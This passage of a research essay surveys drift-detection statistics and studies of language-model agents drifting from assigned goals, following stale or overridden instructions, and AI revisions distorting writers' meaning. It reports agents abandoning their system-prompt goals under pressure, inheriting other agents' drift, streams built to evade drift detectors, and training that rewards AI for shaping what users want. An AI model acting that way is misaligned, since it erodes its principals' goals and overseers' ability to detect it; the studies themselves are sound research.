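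The guarantee holds whatever form the shift takes, even if the data keep drifting during the test. It requires a loss with a known maximum, independent cases, and true answers for at least some of those cases, though the answers can arrive late. It covers only false alarms, so a harmful shift may continue for a long time before the evidence is strong enough. This is especially true under gradual drift, where the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began and many good early cases can hide a recent decline.

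### What detectors miss

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) found no formal definition of a valid drift detector in the literature and gave one. In one version of the definition, a detector is valid if it always makes the right decision given enough data.

A drift detector may never see enough data from before a change to recognize it. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) study detectors that have to learn what normal looks like from the stream itself. If the change comes right after the first observation, no method can realistically detect it, because the data look just like a stream that was always that way. A monitor that uses an AI's early drafts as its baseline has the same problem if the AI misreads the brief in its first reply. Shekhar and Ramdas also describe a trade-off between detecting real changes quickly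 and avoiding false alarms.

Some methods struggle to detect slow change even in long streams. The martingales that Podkopaev and Ramdas tested reliably detected only sharp drifts, and their evidence of drift could weaken as the shifted data became the "new normal". The memorial writer's way of reading had a similar weakness because she compared each changed paragraph with the previous draft.

Detectors can miss some changes no matter how much data arrives. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) shows how to build streams that drift without setting off a given detector. Many detectors compare two neighbouring windows of equal length as they slide along the stream. If the data follow a cycle exactly as long as the window, each window always contains one full cycle, so the two always match even though the data keep changing.

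The researchers tested this on streams of 1,000 cases with windows of 100, using p-values, where a value near zero signals drift. For the cyclic stream, the sliding windows gave values between 0.27 and 0.39 in most of the 500 runs, so they didn't detect the drift. A detector that compared new cases with all earlier ones gave 0.00. But that detector misses changes confined to its initial reference period if the stream then settles at that period's average. Combining detectors can help catch drift that only some of them miss.

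An engineer can also design a detector to ignore certain kinds of change. Water use rises and falls with the time of day and the day of the week. When Hinder and colleagues looked for a leak using one-day windows, the detector flagged weekends. With one-week windows, the weekly cycle cancelled out and the detector mainly picked up the leak. Similarly, a monitor for creative work should ignore the kinds of change a writer expects, but someone has to specify them.

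### Detecting harm without correct answers

Correct answers often arrive late or are expensive to collect, so several recent methods try to estimate harm without them. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors. They use labelled data to set a cut-off on its predictions, then track whether the share of new cases above the cut-off grows. The second model has to mostly rank bad cases above good ones, but it needn't predict the size of each error accurately.

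The second model sometimes flags cases as bad although the first model handles them well. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the average share of such cases doesn't rise above its level in the original data. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. On artificial shifts, the method caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, about 2% of its alarms were false, but it caught 48% of the harmful shifts.

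The assumption fits creative work poorly. An error predictor trained on the writer's reactions to her early drafts would learn that she dislikes adventure plots. Once she falls in love with the chest, the predictor would rate every scene with a smuggler as bad, even though she now likes those scenes. The cases that are supposed to stay rare would make up the whole story, and the monitor would raise a false alarm about a creative reinterpretation.

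*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead treats disagreement between models as a sign of failure. The method's guarantees also hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rates varied noticeably from run to run.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, argue that the assumptions behind label-free guarantees are difficult to validate, and ask for a few true answers instead. Another model labels most of the cases, and people label a small sample that shows how far off the model's labels are. In its simplest form the estimate is

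$$\hat{R} = \underbrace{\text{judged loss, unlabelled cases}}_{\text{many}} + \underbrace{(\text{true loss} - \text{judged loss}), \text{ labelled cases}}_{\text{few}}$$

Suppose a model judge marks 6% of 150 answers as wrong. On 20 further answers that a person also checked, the judge marks 5% as wrong and the person marks 20%. Adding this 15-point difference to the judge's 6% gives an estimated error rate of 21%. The false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the judge is, but a better judge leads to earlier alarms.

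Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model answering questions, with one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. From step 200 they gave it questions chosen to be too hard for it. Its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, or at 530 when it used only the human labels. Even the faster method therefore needed about 220 more human-labelled answers after the error had passed the limit.

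Knowing that a shift has happened may not be enough to estimate the harm. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same shift can come from a real change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. An engineer has to know which it was to estimate the effect on the model. Similarly, when a story stops mentioning the wife, the writer may have changed her mind, or the system may have dropped her original request when it summarised a long conversation. A reader can't tell which from the new text alone.

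### From data streams to drafts

All of these methods need a loss function, and most need some correct answers. A lighthouse story has neither. The nearest substitute is the writer's endorsement. After each round, the system could show her what changed and record a loss of 0 if she approves and 1 if she doesn't. That gives a bounded loss and a true label, but the approach still has several problems.

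One limitation is the small number of cases. Suppose the writer normally rejects 10% of drafts and tolerates a rise to 15%. If she checks once, after twelve rounds, with a 5% false-alarm limit, an exact test would raise an alarm only if she had rejected at least five of the twelve drafts. By then she would hardly need a test to know that something was wrong. The drafts also aren't independent, since each one builds on the last.

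The labels are also less trustworthy than in spam filtering, where the filter's guess doesn't change whether a message is spam. If the writer's taste shifts to match the AI's drafts, her recorded loss stays at zero however far the story moves from what she first wanted.

Even a real rise in loss could mean either that the AI has drifted from what the writer still wants (harmful drift) or that she has changed her mind and the AI is still following her old wish (stale intent). These problems need opposite repairs. Data-stream methods usually assume that the model is out of date, so they don't help choose between versions of a goal, including when an AI agent's own goal drifts.

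The methods are better suited to large numbers of cases. A company with a million writing sessions could show a random sample of users what had changed and track how often they objected. A test like Podkopaev and Ramdas's could then show that a new version of the assistant loses commitments more often than the old one, though not whether this particular writer has lost hers.

Three ideas carry over to a single piece of work. The first is to set a tolerance in advance. The client with weak knees could allow the seat to drop by at most two centimetres but let the colour and the shape of the legs change freely. For the memorial story, the tolerance for leaving out the wife's death is zero.

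The second is to count false alarms over the whole session. One of Kaliutau's checklist judges wrongly rejected 10.4% of harmless texts. If a judge with that error rate checked a story after each of twelve rounds, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 73%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% per check, and a judge that raised so few false alarms would probably miss more real losses.

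The third is to monitor harm instead of change. An alarm that sounds when a research agent's plan no longer resembles its original question measures only how much the plan has changed. For the chair, a direct measure of harm is whether the person can stand up without help, which may be possible with the rail but not with the lowered seat.

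## Which version of the goal should the work be compared with?

Harm has to be measured against a goal, and the goal can change over many rounds. The height of the seat matters a great deal if the client with weak knees still wants an armchair, but it no longer matters if the client has come to accept the rail. A test can compare the work with the first instruction, the latest stated intent, or what the person would endorse if they saw the change clearly.

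### Three verdicts on one story

The latest stated intent is everything the person has asked for and has not withdrawn or replaced, so it usually covers more than the latest message. The smuggler story meets the memorial writer's last request, which was for a slightly less bleak final line, but it fails her latest stated intent because she never withdrew her request for a story about grief.

Stated intent can mislead too. Suppose she had also typed "less about the wife" in round nine, meaning one overlong paragraph, and the AI had applied this to the whole story. Anyone reading her messages could fairly conclude that she no longer wanted the grief in the story. The table shows the verdict on the same final draft under three possible histories.

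| Compared with | The writer tells the AI to drop the elegy and follow the chest | The memorial writer asks only for small changes | The memorial writer also types "less about the wife" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instruction | Departs | Departs | Departs |
| Latest stated intent | Fits | Departs | Fits |
| What she would endorse | Fits | Departs | Departs |

Creative reinterpretation and harmful drift are defined by what the writer would endorse, so the bottom row is right in every case. Comparing the work with the first instruction gives a false alarm about the chest. Comparing it with the stated intent misses a real loss when the writer words one request carelessly. But a program can read both the instruction and the stated intent from the conversation, while what the writer would endorse may not be written down anywhere.

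It also matters who gave each instruction. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives each instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes the rules as ranking developers above users and letting later instructions override earlier ones at the same level. Under these rules, a writer using a magazine's writing tool can override her own earlier brief but not a house style that the magazine has built into the tool.

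### Holding an agent to its first instruction

Tests of goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective, treat the first instruction as correct throughout. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, standing instructions given before the conversation, set the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks served one goal or the other. The researchers then added news stories about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, all favouring the goal the agent had not been given. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change goals.

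The main score compares the share of the budget that went into the right stocks without pressure, $\phi_b$, with the share under pressure, $\phi_e$:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

An agent that puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models, now old, with 20 random variations of each simulation. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A more forceful prompt, which described the goal as the agent's "one and only" and included an instruction to ignore the alternative, significantly reduced drift in every model.

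In another version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions, so it drifted if it kept pursuing profit after that point. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched even after 64. Models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. An AI told to follow the chest could similarly write good new scenes about it but leave the old mourning scenes in place.

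The researchers also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with random text, drift rose as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behavior, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

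### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models and a more explicit prompt. When all the money is invested, their score is the share of it in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini scored at or close to zero.

The researchers then gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from profit, and had it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which work through a problem before answering, usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the goal. Across all the trading tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift.

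Suppose the memorial writer becomes uneasy in round ten, pastes the whole conversation into a better model and asks it to continue. The new model might have kept the grief in the story if it had worked on it from the start, but now it has ten increasingly cheerful drafts to imitate. Giving it the original brief and asking for a fresh draft might work better.

How much drift a model inherits depends on the task. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent sorted a queue of patients. In the equivalent test there, only Qwen3-235B inherited a notable amount of GPT-4o mini's drift. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

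The emergency room example also shows why the first instruction can be a poor standard. The agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition, but faced pressure to treat the sickest first. An agent that gave way got a worse drift score, because the score measures only whether the agent followed its instruction. The person responsible for a real emergency room might not endorse that instruction after seeing its effects.

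### Following the latest stated intent

A person who changes their mind needs the opposite kind of test. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux to measure what happens when replaced or withdrawn requests still influence the result. They call this failure "intent drift", but it is stale intent in the sense used here. IntentFlux represents what the user wants as a set of separate goals, $G$, which the user edits in three ways:

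$$\text{Add}(g):\ G_{t+1} = G_t \cup \{g\}$$

$$\text{Delete}(g):\ G_{t+1} = G_t \setminus \{g\}$$

$$\text{Replace}(g, g'):\ G_{t+1} = (G_t \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}$$

The writer who loved the chest might start with the goals "set in a lighthouse" and "an elegy for the keeper's wife". She then replaces the elegy with "a mystery about the chest". The set of goals after her last edit, $G^*$, is the standard for the finished story, so a draft that is still an elegy fails.

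IntentFlux applies this to tasks that already have a grader, including programming, maths problems, database queries and summaries. The researchers start from the final task and work backwards, adding details the user will later replace and constraints the user will later withdraw. They keep a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade. A language model plays the user, and its closing message asks for the answer without repeating the requirements that still apply.

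Eight models attempted 125 such tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of these models got completely right. The models either received the final task in a single message ("clean") or had to work it out from a conversation with few ("easy") or many ("hard") outdated requests.

| Model | Clean | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 34.4 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 36.8 | 20.0 |
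| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2 | 38.4 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 44.8 | 19.2 |

The clean scores look low partly because 42 of the tasks involve writing text or summaries, where full marks are very hard to get. Gemini got none of those completely right in either condition. Of the other 83 tasks, it solved 79 in the clean condition and 33 in the hard one.

Hard conversations are also longer, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control with Qwen3.5-122B. The user gave all the final requirements in the first message, then sent neutral confirmations until the conversation had as many turns as the version with changes. On a scale from 0 to 1 that allows partial credit, the model scored 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the long conversation without changes and 0.469 in the one with changes, so overall, length alone explains little of the loss. In maths, however,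 the long conversation without changes lowered the score as much as the one with changes.

The control doesn't show that stale intent caused the rest, because it gives the model everything at the start, whereas the conversations with changes also reveal the task bit by bit. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in 414 tasks. Averaged over eight models, accuracy was 91.7% when one message contained the whole task and 55.4% when the user revealed it over several turns. Accuracy fell to 49.9% if the user also changed one requirement, and to 51.0% with two neutral questions about that requirement instead. Revealing the task gradually did far more harm in this experiment than a change of mind. IntentFlux conversations can contain many more changes, so the balance may be different there.

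Large changes tend to do more damage than small ones. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of a set of maths problems when it received each in one message. Its accuracy was 97.0% when the user revised details twice and 87.5% when the user twice moved on to a related task. The writer who turns her elegy into a mystery is closer to switching tasks, since she keeps the lighthouse and its keeper but changes the story's purpose.

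### Keeping a list of what is still wanted

If a model loses track of what the user wants, another program can keep a list of the active requirements. StateForge, a system from Zhang and colleagues, updates this list after every user message and inserts it just before the newest message. It also removes conclusions that depended on a withdrawn requirement. Suppose the AI planned in round two to end the elegy with the keeper scattering flowers at sea. If the user later withdraws the request for an elegy, that ending has to be removed from the plan, along with "an elegy" from the list.

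In separate runs with Qwen3.5-122B, StateForge raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Two existing tools that shorten the conversation by summarising or compacting it scored 0.354 and 0.392. A summary can keep both an old request and its replacement without making clear which one applies.

The advantage may not come from the list's structure, though. The researchers found no reliable difference between StateForge and simpler recaps that used as many model calls. A writer could probably get much of the benefit by asking the AI every few rounds to restate what she currently wants and correcting any mistakes.

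Even a complete and accurate list of the current requirements recovers only part of the lost performance. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the exact final requirements but left the old conversation in place, the score rose to 0.549, well below the 0.778 for a single message. Tack and colleagues found a smaller gap with GPT-5.5 on database queries. After two changes of task, restating everything the user currently wanted raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. Starting a fresh conversation from an agreed brief would remove the old material, but it would also discard any useful ideas missing from the brief.

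### When a request for a new tone counts as drift

The experiment by Dongre and colleagues described earlier counts the user's later requests for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote as pressure to drift, whereas IntentFlux would treat them as a change of goal. The system prompt makes the formal tone "mandatory" on every turn, so these requests can only pull the model away from its goal.

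The main score doesn't check the tone directly. It compares the probabilities that the tested model gives to possible next tokens, $q_t$, with those from GPT-4.1, $p_t$. GPT-4.1 works from the original goal and the conversation so far:

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

$D_t$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It rises if the tested model becomes chatty while GPT-4.1 stays formal. It can also rise if both stay formal but would phrase things differently. Dongre and colleagues don't report how often the models kept the formal tone. In their worked example, the compliance marks cover only word count. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 170 and then 160 words when the limit was 130, then met the limit after a reminder.

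Reminders didn't help every model in this task. The researchers estimated that reminders lowered the level at which divergence would settle from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

Suppose a user asks a formal assistant to be more conversational, and it does so. By Dongre and colleagues' standard, the assistant has drifted. IntentFlux has no grader for tone, but under its rule for updating goals, the user has replaced "formal" with "conversational", so the assistant was right to change, and one that stayed formal would be following stale intent.

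The right version of the goal depends on the situation. If a journal requires a formal tone and a contributor asks the journal's writing tool for something chattier, the tool should stay formal. But if the contributor chose the formal tone and has since changed their mind, the tool should change too. A test therefore has to record who set the tone and whether the person asking has the authority to change it.

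### Holding on too little and holding on too long

An assistant can give up a goal too easily or keep it too long, and avoiding one mistake doesn't guarantee avoiding the other. An assistant that ignored every request for change would look steady in a test of drift but be useless to a writer who had changed her mind.

Menon and colleagues found different weaknesses in different models. In one test, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Gemini 2.5 Flash switched immediately. In another test, the system prompt asked for profit and the next user message asked for low emissions. Gemini usually followed the user, although the system prompt had higher authority, while Qwen followed the system prompt more often. Claude did badly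 on both tests.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues compares the two failures more directly, because the user proposes the same change in both conditions and then either accepts or rejects it. In one example, a customer buying four bags for $300 considers buying only two. The right answer is $150 if the customer accepts the change and $300 if not. Average accuracy was 49.9% after an accepted change and 47.4% after a rejected one, so proposing a change and then rejecting it lowered accuracy at least as much as accepting it.

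Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved when no change was proposed but got wrong when one was. About 60% of these wrong answers contained the proposed idea after it had been rejected, and about 31% contained the old requirement after a change had been accepted. The outdated details didn't necessarily cause the errors, but the pattern is a warning for creative work, where people often raise ideas just to see how they sound. A writer might ask whether the keeper could have caused his wife's death, decide against it, and later find hints of his guilt in the story.

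Reducing one failure can make the other worse. Chen and colleagues trained four models to follow only the requirements still in effect, and on average the models improved after both accepted and rejected changes. But on maths problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 64.1% after accepted changes and fell from 37.9% to 23.3% after rejected ones. A combined score could make this hard to see, so a test should report results for accepted and rejected changes separately.

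### Goals that are hard to write down

All of these tests need a goal that somebody can state in advance. IntentFlux requires a finite set of separate goals. Chen and colleagues accept a change only if it is unambiguous, affects a single requirement and leads to an answer that a program can check. The trading simulation has only two goals, and it is always fairly clear which stocks serve each.

A minimum seat height fits this approach well, but the subject of a story is harder to specify. A program can easily check that the story mentions the wife's death, but the smuggler story passes that check because it still has one sentence about her. "The story must be about grief" is closer to what the memorial writer wants, but a reader has to judge whether a draft satisfies it. Some wishes, like those of Kim and colleagues' essay writer, don't exist when the work starts.

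Asking what the person would endorse means they don't have to list every unacceptable loss in advance, since people can often recognise a loss they never thought to rule out. But their answer may depend on when they are asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers whether AI should satisfy people's past, present or future preferences. It imagines a user, Alice, whose preferences change under an AI's influence, and asks whether the AI is still aligned if "initial Alice" would have found the outcome horrifying. The paper argues that common training methods can reward an AI for influencing what people want or keeping their preferences from changing.

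This makes it even harder to choose between the writer's earlier and later standards. A system judged only by her latest stated intent could do well by steering her towards wishes that are easy to satisfy, such as a brighter ending. Recording what she says she wants in round one and again in round twelve would show whether her answer had changed, but not how much of the change the AI caused.

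## How does AI change what writers mean?

Experiments can estimate how much an AI changes writing by comparing people who write with one and people who write without one. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports a randomised study of this kind with essay writers. It also compares AI revisions of older essays with the revisions their authors made themselves.

### A hundred essays about money

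The researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini, which they could use as they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it lightly, mostly for information or advice, and 12 of these refused to let it generate any of the essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily. The researchers separated light from heavy use at 40% AI-written text, based on participants' own estimates, which they checked against the chat logs.

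A model judge then sorted the essays by whether they argued yes, argued no or stayed neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in every 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 in every 100 heavily assisted ones would be. The light users' essays looked much like the unaided ones.

Heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than unaided writers rated theirs. But they were about as satisfied with them and reported struggling about as much to write them. Their satisfaction doesn't amount to endorsement, because they had no version they had written themselves to compare the essay with.

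The researchers randomly assigned access to the AI, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view about money may have been more willing to let the AI write, and some of them would have written neutral essays anyway. The researchers infer that the heavily assisted essays "fail to convey users' actual opinions", but they had no record of those opinions because their opening questionnaire asked about writing and AI, not money. The AI may also have changed some people's views, in which case a neutral essay would be accurate.

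### What the authors did with the same drafts

The second part of the work has a better baseline. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on every draft, on anything from evidence to word choice, and the students revised their essays. The researchers later gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Every draft therefore has one revision by its author and several by AI, all based on the same comments.

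When the researchers plotted the embeddings, the AI revisions landed in an area with no human essays. Simple word counts partly explain why. The AI figures below are for a general request to revise the essay.

| Feature | Change in students' revisions | Change in AI revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | Down 40–60% |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | Up 57–90% |
| Positive words | Typically under 5% | Up 37–54% |
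| Negative words | Typically under 5% | Up 24–38% |

The AI figures alone would be weak evidence of drift. If an AI halves the number of pronouns, perhaps the expert had told the student to sound less personal. But the students had the same advice and kept nearly all their pronouns, so the advice doesn't explain the cut. What matters is the excess change:

$$\text{excess} = (\text{AI revision} - \text{draft}) - (\text{author's revision} - \text{draft})$$

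Suppose a draft has 40 pronouns, the student's revision has 39 and the AI's has 20. The AI removed 20 and the student removed one, so the excess is 19. This equals the difference between the two revisions, because the draft's count cancels out of the formula. In effect, the AI's revision is compared with an estimate of what the author would have done next, rather than with the first draft.

The researchers also studied about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, each with one review written by a person and one that a detector classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, and focused less on clarity and more on reproducibility. But the two reviews of each paper came from different reviewers, so there was no baseline for what the person who submitted the AI review would have written without AI.

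### Minimal and grammar-only edits

The researchers report that the AI shifted the meaning of essays even when they asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections. The result for minimal edits is weaker than it sounds because the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", so a model that rewrote everything was following instructions. The models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns in response to this prompt, but that doesn't show how they would respond to a request for minimal edits.

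The grammar prompt covered only grammar, but in the main comparison the models also received comments in which the expert could ask for better evidence or reasoning, so the two instructions could conflict. The measured shift in meaning was 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini without the comments, and 0.033 and 0.042 with them. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the comments.

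A small average shift can hide a serious change to one essay. One student thought that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude's grammar edit gives the reason as "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This turns the student's reason for waiting into a reason for going ahead, although the sentence still says that America isn't ready. The edit also drops "perhaps", the kind of change in certainty that Kaliutau found model judges often miss. Finally, it adds that the country should wait only "until we can implement them efficiently", which turns the student's doubt about whether the cars are worth having into a question of when to introduce them.

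The researchers see such examples as part of a general push towards supporting self-driving cars, but they don't count how many conclusions changed. Some of their own material is evidence against such a push. GPT-5 mini's revisions of one sceptical essay, including the grammar edit, still argue against a rapid switch to self-driving cars.

### What the students might have preferred

The students' revisions show what they did, which may differ from what they would have endorsed. One student's draft in favour of self-driving cars called distracted driving the main cause of traffic deaths and added a chatty "you guessed it". The student's revision kept both and added a passage about commuters working or talking to their families on the way. GPT-5 mini removed that phrase and called inattention "a leading contributor". By the human baseline, the AI departed from what the student would have written.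 But the weaker claim is easier to defend, and the student might have welcomed it.

The students never saw the AI's versions. They may have lacked the time or skill to write the essay they wanted, and most people in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues preferred the AI's paragraph to their own. To measure endorsement directly, a follow-up could give writers both revisions unlabelled, with every change marked, and ask which changes they would reject.

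The study also has only one human revision of each draft. If the same student had revised the draft again a week later, the result would have been different, and the study doesn't measure by how much. Some of the gap between a student's revision and the AI's is presumably this ordinary variation, but that can't easily explain why three models all moved 86 essays the same way.

### When people change more than the AI does

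In the essay study, people made small changes and the AI made large ones. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, found something closer to the reverse. They passed short stories along a chain of six stages: a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person took each stage, and in others GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, took all six. The researchers asked both the people and the model to make the story as creative as possible.

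Another AI model labelled what each contributor did to the elements of the story, such as its characters and causal links. In the AI chains, 44% of the operations were paraphrases and 10% added detail to an existing element. People paraphrased much less. In their chains, 14% of the operations dropped an element and 8% transformed one. One draft ended with a woman called Jackie falling from a cliff so that the versions of her in other universes would grow stronger. The next reviser cut this ending and had another character catch her.

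Another human draft, about a young man asleep on a bench, had strayed from its prompt and plan. The next person reinterpreted the scene as an AI waking into its first stream of consciousness. On a seven-point scale, the story's rating for creativity rose from 3.75 to 5.75, and its rating for fit with the prompt rose from 4 to 5.75. The revision departed greatly from the draft but brought the story closer to its prompt, so a detector that compared the revision only with the draft would have flagged it as drift.

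Human revisers can make large changes to a story, and those changes can be wanted, since the instructions invited revisers to add their own ideas. But each reviser was working on a stranger's story, and nobody asked the author of the bench scene what they thought of the change. The two studies may look so different because the students were revising their own essays and had things they wanted to keep.

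The freedom to make large changes didn't lead to higher ratings. Non-expert raters gave all-AI stories an average of 5.10 for creativity and all-human stories 4.35. When people did only the revising in an otherwise AI chain, the final stories averaged 4.54, but this was not significantly different from the all-AI average after correction for multiple comparisons. Revision also can't explain the all-human stories' low scores, because their ratings hardly changed from the first draft to the last.

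The human stories were far more varied, scoring 0.53 for diversity against 0.19 for the AI stories. Li and colleagues calculated this score as one minus a story's average similarity to others written from the same prompt. When a person wrote only the plan, the stories started out varied and then lost 0.04 as the AI revised them, compared with a loss of 0.076 when a person wrote only the draft. The researchers attribute this to the AI keeping the plot elements and evening out the expression. That is an inference for the mixed chains, because they labelled the operations only in the all-human and all-AI chains. The all-human stories also grew more alike during revision, by 0.11, so convergence isn't peculiar to AI.

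### Paying writers to be original

The essay and chain studies gave people little reason to resist an AI's suggestions. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether a reward would change how people behaved. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini. Half competed for a bonus that went only to the most original entries, while the rest could earn one by meeting a standard of technical quality. The software saved each text every five seconds, so the researchers could trace it from first draft to submission.

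Among the story writers with access to the AI, 91% asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and many opened with the narrator waking up somewhere. People seldom submitted them unchanged. The AI's first drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the final AI-assisted texts, averaged over several embedding measures. The final texts were still usually more alike than those of people who wrote without AI.

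The effect of the reward showed up late. The stories of the two groups with AI began to diverge about 12 minutes into the session, when many writers had moved on from requesting drafts to editing them. The originality group hadn't given up on the AI, but its members kept less of what it wrote. Jo and Raghavan measured this by splitting each final text into overlapping sequences of words and counting those that had first appeared in the AI's replies and not in the writer's own prompt:

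$$A = \frac{\text{sequences that came from the AI}}{\text{all sequences in the final text}}$$

For the camera pitches, the median was 67% in the originality group and 87% in the quality group. The originality group's pitches were also significantly more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The stories showed a similar tendency, but it wasn't statistically significant. Some story writers aiming for originality spent up to 50% longer composing prompts, without a matching gain in variety. Most of the gain seems to have come from people's own editing.

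A model judge scored the originality group's pitches slightly lower on technical quality. But among pitches with the same quality score, that group's were still more varied, so worse writing doesn't explain the whole difference. One group was also competing for scarce prizes while the other only had to pass a threshold, so the difference may be partly due to competition rather than the goal.

A bonus for standing out doesn't reward writers for saying what they mean. The story writers had up to five minutes to plan before they could use the AI, but the diversity scores measure how much their stories differ from one another, not how closely they follow those plans. Someone could score well for originality after abandoning everything they had set out to write. The same bonus might have given the writer preparing for a memorial more reason to keep the smugglers.

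### One author's loss and everyone's sameness

Let $m_i$ be the text that writer $i$ wanted to end up with and $f_i$ the text they actually finished. For $n$ writers, the average loss $L$ and the sameness $S$ are

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{distance}(f_i, m_i), \qquad S = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \text{similarity}(f_i, f_j)$$

$S$ and the loss of what writers intended can change independently. Suppose three writers want an elegy, a comedy and a mystery, and an AI gives each of them the story that one of the others wanted. $S$ is the same as if all three had got their own, but every writer has lost the story they meant to write. If all three instead come to want a hopeful ending and get one, $S$ rises, but nobody has lost anything they wanted to keep.

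*The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) measures one kind of loss to individuals, the loss of a recognisable style. Malik and Awan trained software to recognise 50 bloggers from their old posts, then tested it on other posts before and after an AI had rewritten them. It named the right author 81.5% of the time for the originals and 15% of the time after a rewrite for clarity and professionalism. Most of this drop remained when the AI was asked to preserve the author's voice. A conventional grammar corrector lowered accuracy by only 15 points, so the damage comes mainly from generative rewriting. The main test used a very small AI model, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash lowered accuracy nearly as much.

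This test measures voice, and the rewritten posts stayed close to the originals in meaning. It is just as possible for an AI to keep a writer's voice and lose her meaning. It could tell the smuggler story in her own rhythms and vocabulary, and the software would still identify her as the author even though the grief was gone.

Measures of sameness have a different weakness, which is that text length can affect them. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths. With one older embedding model, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, although the writers and topics were the same. A forum where people start writing longer posts could therefore appear to be converging. The story experiments are less exposed to this problem because Jo and Raghavan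 kept their stories between 250 and 350 words, and Li and colleagues found no relation between length and their diversity score.

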